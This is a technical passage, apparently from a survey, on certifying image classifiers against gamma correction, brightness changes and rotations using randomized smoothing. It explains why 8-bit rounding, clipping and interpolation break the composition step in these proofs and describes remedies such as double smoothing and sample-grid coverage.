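| ImageNet | 2.5 | 38% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.98 |
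| ImageNet | 3.0 | 29% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.48 |

The certified accuracies apply at the full radius R when an attacker edits the stored file. They are lower when the attacker alters the signal, because guaranteeing a given signal radius requires a larger R. On CIFAR-10, guaranteeing a signal radius of 0.25 requires R = 0.47, which lowers certified accuracy moderately, from about 70 to about 63 per cent. On ImageNet, a signal radius of 0.5 requires R = 2.02, and certified accuracy falls from 74 to about 40 per cent.

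The simple subtraction somewhat overstates the ImageNet loss. After rounding, a change of u levels becomes a change of at most ⌈u⌉ levels, and ⌈u⌉² is never more than 1 + 3u². Summed over all values, this shows that a radius of √(d/255² + 3r²) at the stored image is also sufficient. For r = 0.5, the required radius is then 1.75 instead of 2.02, which puts the certified accuracy between 40 and 56 per cent. The threshold of 1.52 remains, because even the smallest signal change can alter every stored value by one level if all the values lie close enough to a halfway mark.

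Deterministic certificates lose the most, because they are strongest at small radii. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* reports certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4 per cent at 1.0. Both radii are below the threshold, so neither result gives a worst-case guarantee for the signal.

The ImageNet accuracies from Hedayatnia and colleagues come from only 100 test images, so each has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Their CIFAR-10 figures come from 500. Sun and colleagues report lower ImageNet accuracies for their own method, 60.6 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0 at 1.0. They wanted a single classifier that works at both small and large radii. A first smoothed network chooses the noise level for each image, a second classifies the image with that noise, and the method certifies the smaller of the two networks' radii. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in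 *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to serve as both the denoiser and the classifier. They report an average gain of 5.3 per cent on ImageNet over an earlier diffusion-based method, and up to 11.6 per cent at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) is older but still ahead at two of the CIFAR-10 radii, with certified accuracy of 82.2 per cent at 0.25 and 70.7 per cent at 0.5, measured on 512 images. Its classifier picks the class label that best helps an image-generating network remove the noise, and certifying one image takes about a billion runs of that network.

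### The condition for transfer

An additive certificate of radius R applies to a digital image x′ = x + δ whenever the norm of δ, including the rounding error, is at most R. This holds even if δ doesn't look like noise. For example, if a gamma correction changes each value of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most one level, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.22, so a certificate of radius 0.32 covers it.

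The condition also applies in reverse, which matters because a defender usually receives only the altered file x′. Fischer and colleagues point out that a certificate of radius R around x′ also covers the unknown original x. The perturbation from x′ back to x is −δ, which has the same norm as δ and already undoes the rounding. By contrast, a certificate over rotation angles covers only exact rotations of x, and a rotated picture whose pixels have been resampled and rounded is generally not one of them.

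## Why do certificates against gamma correction, brightness change and rotation fail after rounding?

Many ordinary edits are far too large for an additive certificate. For example, brightening every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture by 10 levels produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 15.2, about five times the largest certified radius quoted above. Researchers therefore certify such edits by their parameter, such as the number of levels added or the angle of rotation. The usual proofs require two edits in a row to equal a single edit of the same kind, and rounding, clipping and interpolation can each break that equality.

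### Smoothing over a parameter

Let ψ_γ(x) be the image x after a transformation with parameter γ, for example a rotation by γ degrees. A classifier smoothed over this parameter draws random parameters β, applies ψ_β to the image it receives, and labels each result with the base classifier. It then returns the most frequent label, as in smoothing with Gaussian noise.

Fischer and colleagues proved a certificate for transformations whose parameters add, which means that

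ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x)

for every image and every pair of parameters. A transformation with a rule of this kind is composable. Suppose that β comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that at least a share p_A of the votes goes to the top class. The smoothed classifier then gives x and ψ_γ(x) the same label for every γ of size up to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, measured in units of the parameter. With σ = 30 degrees and p_A = 0.9, it is 38 degrees. Adding noise to pixels is the special case where the parameter is a list of d numbers, one for each colour value. *Supplementary Material for Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* proves a slightly more general version, in which the random parameters can have different spreads, such as a wider one for horizontal shifts than for vertical ones.

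### Parameters that multiply

Gamma correction raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power γ. This darkens the picture if γ is above 1 and brightens it if γ is below 1. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, because (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so Fischer and colleagues' theorem applies to log γ. Muravev and Petiushko instead proved a certificate for γ itself.

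They draw the random factor β from a Rayleigh distribution, which produces only positive numbers. Its cumulative distribution function is

F(z) = 1 − e^(−z²/(2σ²)).

A factor of 1 leaves an image unchanged, so the distribution should be concentrated near 1. This rules out the exponential distribution, whose density is highest at 0. Muravev and Petiushko set σ to 1/√(2 ln 2), or about 0.85, which puts the median at 1 and simplifies the function to F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²).

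If the top class receives at least a share p_A of the votes, and p_A is above one half, the label stays the same for every gamma factor between

γ₁ = √(log p_A / log ½) and γ₂ = √(log(1 − p_A) / log ½).

For p_A = 0.9, the first ratio is 0.105/0.693 = 0.152, whose square root is 0.39. The second is 2.303/0.693 = 3.32, whose square root is 1.82. The certificate therefore covers every factor from 0.39 to 1.82. Within that range, an attacker can move a pixel from level 64 to anywhere between about 21 and 149.

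The interval extends by a larger factor below 1 than above it. Gaussian smoothing over log γ always certifies a factor and its inverse together, so if its certificate reached up to 1.82, it would reach down only to 0.55. In Muravev and Petiushko's experiments, Rayleigh smoothing did better than the symmetric alternatives for small gamma factors. The interval also widens if the program separately bounds the runner-up class's share of the votes. With p_A = 0.6, it runs from 0.86 to 1.15 if the runner-up could hold all the remaining votes, and from 0.71 to 1.33 if its share is at most 0.2.

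### The step that needs exact composition

Suppose an attacker applies a gamma correction with γ > 1, and the program then smooths over random factors β. The proof compares the votes on the attacked image with the votes on the original.

1. Each vote on the attacked image is f(ψ_β(ψ_γ(x))), where f is the base classifier. Because the transformation is composable, this equals f(ψ_{βγ}(x)). The votes on the attacked image are therefore votes on the original image, with every random factor multiplied by γ.
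2. The proof assumes only that at least a share p_A of the original votes goes to the top class. Multiplying by γ makes large factors more common. The worst possible base classifier therefore chooses the top class for every factor up to F⁻¹(p_A) and another class for every larger one.
3. For that classifier, the top-class share after the attack is the probability that βγ is at most F⁻¹(p_A), which is F(F⁻¹(p_A)/γ). This is above one half as long as γ is below γ₂.

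With p_A = 0.9, an attack with γ = 1.5 lowers the guaranteed share to 0.64, and the share falls to one half at γ = 1.82. For γ < 1, the same argument with the directions reversed gives γ₁.

Only step 1 involves the image. It replaces two transformations with one, and this replacement has to be exact. Steps 2 and 3 use just the numbers β and γ.

Let Q stand for the rounding and clipping that take place when someone saves an image. If the program applies Q to each copy just before classifying it, the vote is

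f(Q(ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)))) = f(Q(ψ_{βγ}(x))).

The two transformations are still next to each other, so they combine, and Q counts as part of the base classifier. The proof goes through as before. An attacker who saves the altered picture puts Q in a different place:

f(ψ_β(Q(ψ_γ(x)))).

Q now comes between the two transformations, so in general no single factor turns x into ψ_β(Q(ψ_γ(x))). Step 1 therefore fails, and the later steps don't apply to these votes.

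A certificate against gamma correction covers only the gamma-corrected versions of a picture, which form a one-dimensional curve in a space with thousands of dimensions. Rounding nearly always moves the picture off that curve, so the proof no longer covers it. Additive certificates avoid this problem because a rounding error is itself an additive perturbation, so the saved picture is still the original picture plus some list of numbers.

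An artificial example shows that the certificate itself can be false after rounding. In it, a picture has only the colour values 10 and 255, and the base classifier answers "truck" if any value is exactly 0 and "frog" otherwise. No exact gamma correction turns 10 into 0, so all 100,000 random copies get the label "frog", and the theorem certifies every factor from about 0.01 to 3.7. An attacker then applies γ = 2 and saves the result, which rounds the dark values to 0. They remain 0 under every further correction, so all the votes go to "truck". No sensible network works like this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier.

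Smoothing over a parameter can still be a useful defence without a valid proof. Fischer and colleagues tried it on rotations of up to 30 degrees, ignoring interpolation and rounding. The smoothed classifier was 85 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by the most damaging of 100 random angles, compared with 26 per cent for the unsmoothed classifier. Fischer and colleagues call this version a heuristic and issue no certificates for it.

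### Gamma correction at 8 bits

The table shows how four pixels change under an attack with γ = 2, a save at 8 bits, and a smoothing step that draws β = ½. In exact arithmetic the two gamma corrections cancel, so each pixel should return to its original level.

| Original level | After γ = 2 | Saved as | After β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 2 | 22.6 |
| 50 | 9.80 | 10 | 50.5 |
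| 200 | 156.86 | 157 | 200.1 |

Rounding damages dark pixels most because squaring pushes their levels close together. Levels 0 to 11 all become 0, and levels 12 to 19 all become 1. Across the full range, the 256 levels are reduced to 192. Reversing the correction brings a pixel of level 20 back as about 23, but no later gamma correction can restore a pixel of level 10, because it has become 0 and 0 raised to any positive power is 0.

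The error in a single pixel can be much larger than 10 levels. If the program draws β = 0.25 instead, the exact combination has a factor of 0.5 and turns level 10 into about 50, but the saved pixel stays at 0. The Rayleigh distribution produces a β of 0.25 or less in about 4 per cent of copies.

The order of the two corrections matters. If the attacker brightens with γ = ½ and the program then darkens with β = 2, every pixel ends up within about one level of its original value.

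Muravev and Petiushko call the difference G_β(G_γ(x)) − G_{βγ}(x) the conversion error, where G is gamma correction and G_γ(x), the attacker's result, has been saved in an image format. They found that this error is usually too big to ignore at 8 bits. More bits make it much smaller, and at 16 bits the pixel of level 10 would come back as 10.01.

### Brightness changes that clip

The parameter of a brightness change is the number of levels b added to every value, and two successive shifts add up. Rounding alone does not invalidate a brightness certificate. If an attacker brightens a stored picture by 10.4 levels, every value ends in .4 and rounds down, so the saved picture is exactly the original brightened by 10 levels. A certificate that covers a shift of 10 therefore covers it.

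Clipping at the maximum level of 255 breaks the certificate. Suppose two pixels have levels 150 and 220. An attacker adds 60 levels, which gives 210 and 280, but the file stores 210 and 255. If the smoothing step then subtracts 60 levels, the pixels become 150 and 195. The first pixel is back at its original level but the second is 25 levels too dark, and no single brightness change has that effect on both pixels.

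If the program also clips its own copies, two increases still combine exactly, because a value pushed past 255 ends at 255 whether the increases are applied separately or together. An increase followed by a decrease doesn't combine this way, and a normal distribution for β produces both increases and decreases. Greater bit depth doesn't help, because clipping depends on the ends of the range, not the spacing of the levels.

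### Rotations that interpolate

After a rotation, the pixels of the new picture usually fall between those of the old one, so the program has to estimate their values. Bilinear interpolation uses a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. Rotating a continuous picture twice gives the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, but this is generally no longer true when each rotation is followed by interpolation.

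Suppose a black picture has a single pixel of level 200 directly to the right of the centre. A rotation by 90 degrees maps the pixel grid onto itself, so the bright pixel moves directly above the centre and stays at level 200. A rotation by 45 degrees spreads the brightness over three pixels. The pixel diagonally above and to the right of the centre gets level 117, and the pixels directly to the right and directly above get level 41 each. A second rotation by 45 degrees averages these values again and leaves the pixel directly above the centre at only about 76, compared with 200 after a single 90-degree rotation.

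The interpolation error is the difference between the result of two interpolated rotations and that of a single one. In this example it appears before any rounding to 8 bits, so greater bit depth would not remove it. Rounding then adds another, usually smaller, error. Scaling also causes interpolation errors, and Muravev and Petiushko note that these are larger when a picture is shrunk than when it is enlarged, because enlargement is in theory reversible.

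### Certifying the received picture

The certificate so far applies to the original picture x, but a defender who has only the received picture x′ wants to know whether an earlier transformation could have changed its label. Fischer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A distributional guarantee comes from a test set of original pictures and describes how often the classifier should withstand an attack on similar ones. An individual guarantee applies to the particular picture received.

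For additive perturbations, a certificate around x′ also covers x. The same would hold for any transformation that composes exactly. Suppose x′ is the original image x rotated by 10 degrees, and a defender proves that the label of x′ stays the same under every rotation of up to 30 degrees. If rotations composed exactly, rotating x′ back by 10 degrees would produce x, so x would have the same label.

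Rotating x′ back with interpolation produces a blurred version of x. The proof covers the blurred version but may not cover x itself, so it can be correct for every interpolated rotation of x′ without showing whether the attacker changed the label. Gamma correction at 8 bits has the same problem, since no correction can turn a saved 0 back into the original 10.

Fischer and colleagues observe that several earlier methods for geometric transformations gave only the distributional guarantee. The defender doesn't know which original led to x′, so an individual guarantee requires bounding the error for every original that could have.

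### Resolvable and differentially resolvable transformations

A useful classification of these transformations comes from Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, a framework for certifying classifiers against many kinds of edit. A transformation is resolvable if applying it with parameter α and then with β always equals applying it once with some parameter γ_α(β). The rule γ_α also has to be smooth and must never give the same result for two different values of β. Addition and multiplication by a positive factor both qualify, and so do more complicated rules. Li and colleagues write a change of brightness and contrast as e^k(x + b), where b is the brightness shift and k sets the contrast. Two such changes in a row combine into

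e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂),

which is a change of the same form. The contrast parameters add, but the second brightness shift is rescaled by the first change in contrast.

A transformation φ is differentially resolvable if a resolvable transformation can turn any one of its results into any other. For rotation, addition does this, because the picture rotated by 12 degrees equals the picture rotated by 10 degrees plus the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two.

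| Transformation | Class | Rule in exact arithmetic | What breaks the rule in a saved picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | resolvable | squared blur radii add | rounding |
| Brightness | resolvable | shifts add | clipping |
| Brightness and contrast | resolvable | contrast parameters add, second shift is rescaled | rounding and clipping |
| Translation by whole pixels | resolvable | shifts add | loss of pixels at the edge |
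| Rotation, scaling | differentially resolvable | none, because of interpolation | – |

Li and colleagues class translation as additive if the empty edge is filled by reflection, but not if it is filled with black. On the usual reading of reflection, however, translation isn't additive in that case either. A row of pixels 10, 20, 30 shifted one place to the right becomes 10, 10, 20, and shifting it back gives 10, 20, 20. The first shift removes the 30, and reflection cannot restore it.

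For differentially resolvable transformations, Li and colleagues use a proof that never combines two rotations. They smooth with ordinary Gaussian noise, compute an additive certificate at many sample angles, and show that the picture at every angle in between lies within the certified radius of a sample. Interpolation doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the certified set already consists of interpolated pictures. Rounding still changes the saved picture slightly, so the certificate needs some spare radius. In some of their experiments, Li and colleagues allow an extra perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.05, to represent an attacker who performs the transformation imprecisely. This is slightly less than the typical 8-bit rounding error of 0.063 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and far less than the 0.44 for a 224 × 224 picture.

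Muravev and Petiushko cite *TSS* as an example of work in the idealised setting, without interpolation, rounding or clipping. This is inaccurate for rotation and scaling, where Li and colleagues bound the interpolation error, but fair for brightness and contrast. The formula e^k(x + b) contains no rounding or clipping, and they state that they consider "pure brightness and contrast changes", unlike an earlier method, Semantify-NN, which clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

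The omission matters because the certified changes are large. Li and colleagues certify ImageNet pictures against brightness shifts of up to 40 per cent of the range, or 102 levels up or down. Only pixels between levels 102 and 153 would stay within the range under both extremes. Saving the shifted image would clip every other pixel under one of them.

They suggest that readers can include clipping by treating the two clipping thresholds as additional parameters and applying the same method. This doesn't seem to satisfy their own definition, which forbids different parameters from leading to the same combined result. Once a first step has raised everything below level 50 to 50, a second step that clips at level 10 changes nothing, and neither does one that clips at level 30, so the combined result is the same. A proof along these lines would need a weaker definition or an extra argument.

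Gamma correction avoids this difficulty because it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps every other value between them. The attacker's result therefore never needs clipping, and the only loss comes from rounding. Muravev and Petiushko chose gamma correction because it is important and simple. They say it is easy to certify in the realistic setting because its output stays between 0 and 1, once an extra layer of Gaussian smoothing absorbs the conversion error.

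### Exact composition in later work

Later methods cover more transformations, but many still assume exact composition. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies resolvable transformations and their combinations, and lists gamma correction among the edits that are hard to certify. Resolvability requires exact composition, which fails when an attacker saves the picture and its pixel values are rounded, so a certificate of this kind doesn't automatically extend to image files. *GSmooth* trains a separate network to approximate transformations that have no simple formula, such as defocus blur and pixelation.

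This matters for watermarks, which are hidden messages that identify an image's owner. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the watermark check as a classifier and smooths it over changes to pixel values and pixel coordinates. People who copy a watermarked picture normally rotate, resize or brighten it and then save it as a file. A guarantee over coordinates applies to that file only if the proof also accounts for interpolation and rounding.

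## How can a certificate take the conversion error into account?

A certificate over a transformation's parameter can be wrong on ordinary photographs if it ignores interpolation and rounding. Fischer and colleagues checked this by smoothing a standard network over rotations, computing the radius that the theorem would give in exact arithmetic, and classifying pictures under rotations sampled within that radius. For 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures, they found a rotation that changed the label. Retraining and testing the network on pictures with blackened corners reduced the number to 10. When they then replaced the attacker's rotation and the smoothing rotation with a single combined rotation, they found no rotations that changed the label.

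The failures therefore came from the conversion error, the difference between applying two transformations in a row and applying the single combined one. Fischer and colleagues propose double smoothing to address this, and Muravev and Petiushko apply it to gamma correction. Double smoothing makes the base classifier insensitive to errors of that size without removing the conversion error itself.

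### Double smoothing

For gamma correction, the conversion error is

ε(β, γ, x) = G_β(G_γ(x)) − G_{βγ}(x),

where the attacker saves G_γ(x) as an image file before the smoothing step applies β. Suppose that the ℓ2 norm of this error is at most E. The two pictures in the formula are then at most E apart, so a classifier whose label is constant within E of G_{βγ}(x) gives them both the same label. The votes on the attacked picture are once again votes on the original picture with every random factor multiplied by γ. This restores the step of the proof that rounding had broken.

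Gaussian smoothing can supply a classifier of this kind. The full method has an inner layer of Gaussian noise and an outer layer of random gamma corrections:

1. Choose an attack interval Γ, such as all factors from 0.86 to 1.15. On a sample of pictures and random factors β, find the largest conversion error that any γ in Γ can cause, and pick an E that bounds it in a large share q_E of cases.
2. Take the picture to be certified, draw n_γ random factors β, and make one gamma-corrected copy with each.
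3. Add Gaussian noise to each of these copies n_ε times, classify the results, and compute an ordinary ℓ2 certificate from the vote. Count the copy as a vote for its top class only if the certified radius is at least E. Otherwise count it as an abstention.
4. From the n_γ outer votes, compute a lower bound p_A on the top class's share and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's.
5. Subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B, where ρ bounds the probability that an outer vote is unreliable.
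6. Put the adjusted values into the certificate for gamma factors, and keep only the part of the resulting interval that lies inside Γ.

The program runs the network n_ε · n_γ times per picture, because every outer vote requires an inner vote of its own.

With q_E = 0.9, Muravev and Petiushko measured E = 0.18 on CIFAR-10 for factors from 0.86 to 1.15, and E = 0.22 for factors from 0.71 to 1.33. Both values exceed 0.109, the largest error that a single 8-bit save can cause in a picture of this size. A random factor below 1 brightens the saved picture and enlarges the rounding errors in its dark pixels.

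The inner layer uses noise with σ = 0.25 and draws 50 noisy copies for each vote. For a certified radius of 0.18, the vote must show that the top class has a share of at least 76 per cent, and for 0.22 at least 81 per cent. At an error rate of 0.001, at least 48 of the 50 copies must agree for the smaller radius and 49 for the larger. Even if all 50 agree, the radius is only about 0.28, so a larger E would require more copies or stronger noise.

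The last step is necessary because E is the maximum error over Γ only. A factor outside Γ may cause a larger error than the inner layer can tolerate, so the certificate covers only factors in Γ, even when the vote would support a wider range.

### The failure probability

An outer vote can be unreliable for three reasons, and Muravev and Petiushko add up their probabilities:

ρ ≤ α + (1 − q_E) + α_E.

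The first term is the chance that the inner vote gives a bound that is too high. The second is the chance that the conversion error exceeds E. The third is the chance that the sample used to choose E was unrepresentative, so that the error stays within E with probability below q_E. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most their sum. With α = 0.001, q_E = 0.9 and α_E = 0.01, ρ is at most 0.001 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.111.

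This correction is large. If 90 per cent of the outer votes provably go to the top class, the uncorrected certificate covers factors from 0.39 to 1.82. Subtracting 0.111 from 0.9 leaves 0.789, which shrinks the interval to 0.58–1.50 before the program cuts it to Γ. Certifying the whole interval from 0.86 to 1.15 requires a p_A of about 0.71 instead of 0.60, and certifying the interval from 0.71 to 1.33 requires about 0.82 instead of 0.71.

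About 90 per cent of ρ comes from the 10 per cent of cases where the error exceeds E. A larger E would make these cases rarer, but it would also require a larger inner radius, and more of the copies would end in abstention.

Fischer and colleagues choose the opposite balance for rotations. They pick an E so large that, for a given picture, at most one random rotation in a thousand produces an error above E, and they subtract only 0.001 from p_A. They also set the error rate of each inner vote to 0.005/n_γ, so that the probability of any inner vote failing is at most 0.005.

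### Clipping makes the error unbounded

Double smoothing works for gamma correction because rounding errors are small, but clipping errors can be large. If a brightness change leaves just 100 colour values 25 levels too dark, the error has an ℓ2 norm of 0.98.

Fischer and colleagues encountered this problem with sound recordings. A change of volume multiplies every value of the signal by a constant, and two changes in a row would combine exactly if the computer did not store the result in 16 bits. For 92 of 100 recordings, the bound on the conversion error was at most 0.0055. For the others it was far larger, because amplification had pushed many parts of the signal past the maximum value. These parts were clipped and could not be recovered, so no useful bound existed.

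### Guarantees for a population of pictures

E is a statistical estimate. When a defender estimates it on a dataset, the guarantee is distributional, meaning it holds only for a stated share of pictures from the same source. Muravev and Petiushko also describe an individual guarantee, but they test only the distributional one in their experiments.

Their definition of q_E pools pictures and random factors, so a value of 0.9 means that the error stays below E in 90 per cent of all combinations of the two. The failures may be concentrated in a few pictures. If so, subtracting 0.111 is too much for most pictures and too little for those few.

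A gamma correction of 1.15 lowers every colour value in a nearly black CIFAR-10 picture from level 1 to 0.44, and saving the picture rounds the values to 0. If the smoothing step then draws β = ½, combining the two corrections without rounding would raise every value to about level 10.5, but the saved picture stays black. The conversion error has a norm of 2.3, almost 13 times the bound of 0.18. About 43 per cent of the random factors give an error above the bound for this picture, so an allowance of 10 per cent is too small.

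Fischer and colleagues treat the randomness of the rotations and of the pictures separately. They check whether E holds for a single picture under nearly all random rotations, then measure the share of pictures for which it does, q_E. A certificate then has its full strength for that share of pictures and none for the rest. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, they needed E = 0.55 to reach a q_E of 0.99. On ImageNet, an E of 0.95 covered 75 per cent of pictures, 1.20 covered 97 per cent, and 1.35 covered 99 per cent.

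Testing a few angles does not guarantee finding the largest error over a range of angles. Fischer and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers, to give each pixel a lower and an upper bound that hold for every angle in the range. The bounds are loose when the range of angles is wide, so the program splits it into small pieces and takes the worst result. This took too long for ImageNet, so they used the largest error among ten random angles instead. Formally, their ImageNet certificates hold only against an attacker who also chooses angles at random.

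An attacker who can choose the picture can get around a distributional guarantee. Estimating E requires nothing secret, so the attacker can run the same calculation on thousands of pictures and submit only those whose error exceeds the bound. Very dark pictures are good candidates when the transformation is gamma correction, and pictures with fine, high-contrast patterns are good candidates when it is rotation. An error above E doesn't necessarily change the label, but it could, because the proof no longer applies. Errors can also exceed E without an attacker, for example if a defender estimates E on daytime photographs and the system later receives pictures taken at night.

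The guarantee is more convincing when somebody else picks the picture and the attacker may only transform it. To measure how well a classifier withstands such attacks, a defender can also use a tighter method, which estimates a separate E for each original picture in the test set. On CIFAR-10, this method gave an average E of 0.34 for rotations, compared with a single E of 0.55 for the whole dataset. But the method requires the original, so it can't certify a picture that someone may already have altered.

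### Bounding every possible original

For an individual guarantee, the program must bound the original picture's conversion error from the received picture x′, without access to the original. Fischer and colleagues solve this by computing a range for every pixel of the original, wide enough to include every picture that some rotation in Γ could have turned into x′. They call this the inverse computation.

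Suppose that a received pixel has the value 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that one of the four original pixels behind it had a weight of 0.4 in the bilinear interpolation. The other three had a combined weight of 0.6 and values between 0 and 1, so they contributed at most 0.6. The original pixel with weight 0.4 was therefore at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which does not narrow the range because no pixel exceeds 1. From a single received pixel, we thus know that the original one was between 0.75 and 1.

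The angle is unknown, so the full computation has to allow for all of them:

1. For each received pixel, find the part of the original from which it could have come. A single angle would give a point, and a range of angles gives a small box.
2. For each original pixel near that box, compute a range as above, using the smallest weight it could have had. If the box overlaps several squares of the pixel grid, use a range that covers all of them.
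3. Intersect the ranges that different received pixels give for the same original pixel.
4. Repeat the calculation with these narrower ranges for the neighbouring pixels, which at first could have had any value. Fischer and colleagues do this ten times.

The program then draws a random angle β. It rotates the received picture by β, rotates the whole set of possible originals by β plus every angle in Γ, and takes the largest distance between the two results. After repeating this for many random angles, it can choose an E that nearly always holds for this picture. It also splits Γ into small pieces, and if the ranges for one piece contradict each other, it can rule out the angles in that piece.

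Rounding widens the ranges because a received value may be up to half a level away from the exact weighted average. Dividing by a weight of 0.4 increases that half level to 1.25 levels. Fischer and colleagues state that all their estimates of E include both interpolation and 8-bit rounding.

On MNIST, where most of each picture is black, the inverse computation worked. With E = 0.45 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the method certified that 81 per cent of attacked digits received the same label as their unknown originals. Smoothing took 25 seconds per picture, and the error analysis added about a quarter of a second. On ImageNet, the estimates of E were around 40, whereas Gaussian smoothing could handle at most about 2. The ranges remained wide for some pixels, even though a person could easily recognise the reconstructed picture.

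Gamma correction is simpler to invert, because each received value depends on only one original value. For a known factor close to 1, a received level usually has only one or two possible original levels. Black is again the hard case. If factors up to 1.15 are possible, a received 0 could originally have been 0 or 1, so an entirely black received picture could come from the nearly black picture described above. An individual bound has to allow for this, which makes E so large that the program does not certify the picture. This is the right outcome, because the proof gives no basis for certifying such a picture, but with a distributional bound the program would have certified it anyway.

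### Filtering and vignetting

Even with a known original, the interpolation error of an ordinary photograph is far too large for Gaussian smoothing. Fischer and colleagues reduce it by changing the picture in two ways before classification. Vignetting blackens everything outside a central circle, or a central rectangle for translations, because a transformation loses parts of the picture at the edges. A Gaussian blur removes fine detail, where most of the remaining interpolation error lies.

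The table gives the largest rotation errors they observed with and without each step.

| Steps applied | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Vignette only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Vignette and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Vignetting does not change the MNIST figure when blur is present, because the corners of those pictures are already black. It still matters for individual guarantees on MNIST, since the defender cannot assume that the unseen original had black corners. These guarantees also depend on blur, without which the share of certified digits fell from 81 to 11 per cent.

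Neither step weakens the proof, as long as the program applies it to every picture in the same way. Both remove information the classifier could have used, and the circle alone discards about 21 per cent of a square picture.

These steps are not enough for every transformation. Muravev and Petiushko tested shrinking a picture and then enlarging it back to its original size. The average interpolation error on CIFAR-10 was too large for double smoothing to give acceptable accuracy, and the problem persisted for high-resolution pictures.

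### Covering the transformation with samples

*TSS* avoids the conversion error by certifying a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at sample angles. The certificate holds if M, the largest distance from any rotated picture to the nearest sample, is smaller than the certified radius R at every sample. M is hard to bound because there are infinitely many angles.

Li and colleagues do this with two grids of angles. The coarse grid contains the N angles at which the program certifies the classifier. Between each pair of neighbours lies a fine grid of n angles, at which the program only rotates the picture and measures its squared distance to the two coarse samples. Between two neighbouring fine angles, the squared distance cannot exceed the average of its two measured values by more than

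L · (b − a) / ((N − 1)(n − 1)),

where a and b are the ends of the range of angles, and L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle.

The formula for L follows from the geometry. A point at distance d from the centre moves d pixels for every radian of rotation. Its colour changes at most as fast as this movement multiplied by the largest difference between neighbouring pixels on its path. The derivative of a squared difference is twice the difference times its rate of change, so the pixel contributes at most

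2 · d · (largest neighbour difference) · (largest colour value),

and L is the sum over all pixels and colour channels. Because L depends on the picture but not on the classifier, a defender can compute M once and reuse it for any network.

Using two grids greatly reduces the computation. In one CIFAR-10 setting, N was 556 and n was 200, so a single grid with the same spacing would have required smoothing at about 111,000 angles instead of 556. The program also stops drawing noisy copies at an angle as soon as it has shown that R exceeds M, and stops processing the picture if it fails to show this at even one angle.

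This bound covers interpolation but not the final save. Since the proof compares pictures by their ℓ2 distance, rounding is simple to add. The saved picture differs from the exact interpolated one by at most √d/(2·255), where d is now the number of colour values, so it is enough to require

R > M + √d/(2·255)

instead of R > M. The extra radius is 0.109 for CIFAR-10 and 0.76 for 224 × 224 pictures. Rounding is therefore a modest addition on small pictures but a serious one on ImageNet.

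*TSS* also starts from the original picture, so its guarantee is distributional. It could give an individual guarantee only if the defender could first bound the set of possible originals.

### Learning the transformation

For edits such as zoom blur, which have no convenient formula from which to derive a Lipschitz constant, *GSmooth* certifies its trained imitation of the edit, called a surrogate. The surrogate has the form

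τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ turns the parameter θ into a list of numbers, F₂ does the same for the picture x, and H turns the sum of the two lists back into a picture. In the version used for practical certificates, F₁ is a linear function with matrix A₁.

If transforming a picture by ξ always shifted its list F₂(x) by A₁ξ, two transformations would simply add up. In practice the shift differs somewhat from this. *GSmooth* therefore uses two kinds of random noise, one with standard deviation σ₁ on the parameter and another with standard deviation σ₂ on the internal list, to absorb the part that doesn't add up. The certified radius is

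R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M\*), with M\* = √(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²),

where r is the largest mismatch between the actual rate at which the list shifts and the rate A₁. If r is 0, this is the usual radius for smoothing over a parameter. With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.3, M\* rises from 4 to 5, and the radius shrinks by a fifth.

This certificate applies to the surrogate. For the real edit, *GSmooth* proves that the radius is greater than R(1 − Aε) if the surrogate's output is always within a sufficiently small distance ε of the real result. The constant A depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. The paper concludes that the reduction is negligible in practice, and its experiments include the correction.

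The rounding error from saving a picture in 8 bits could in principle count as part of ε, since the saved picture is the unrounded result plus that error. On CIFAR-10, this would increase ε by up to 0.109, and ε might then be too large for the theorem. The condition on ε is also difficult to verify. Comparing the surrogate with the real edit on sample pictures shows how large the error usually is, but a worst-case certificate requires a limit that holds for every picture and every parameter in the range. Without such a limit, the guarantee is again distributional at best.

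### Putting the transformation inside the network

Deterministic methods need no composition rule, because they apply the transformation only once. They compute a set containing every version of the picture the attacker could produce, then pass this set through the classifier using bound propagation.

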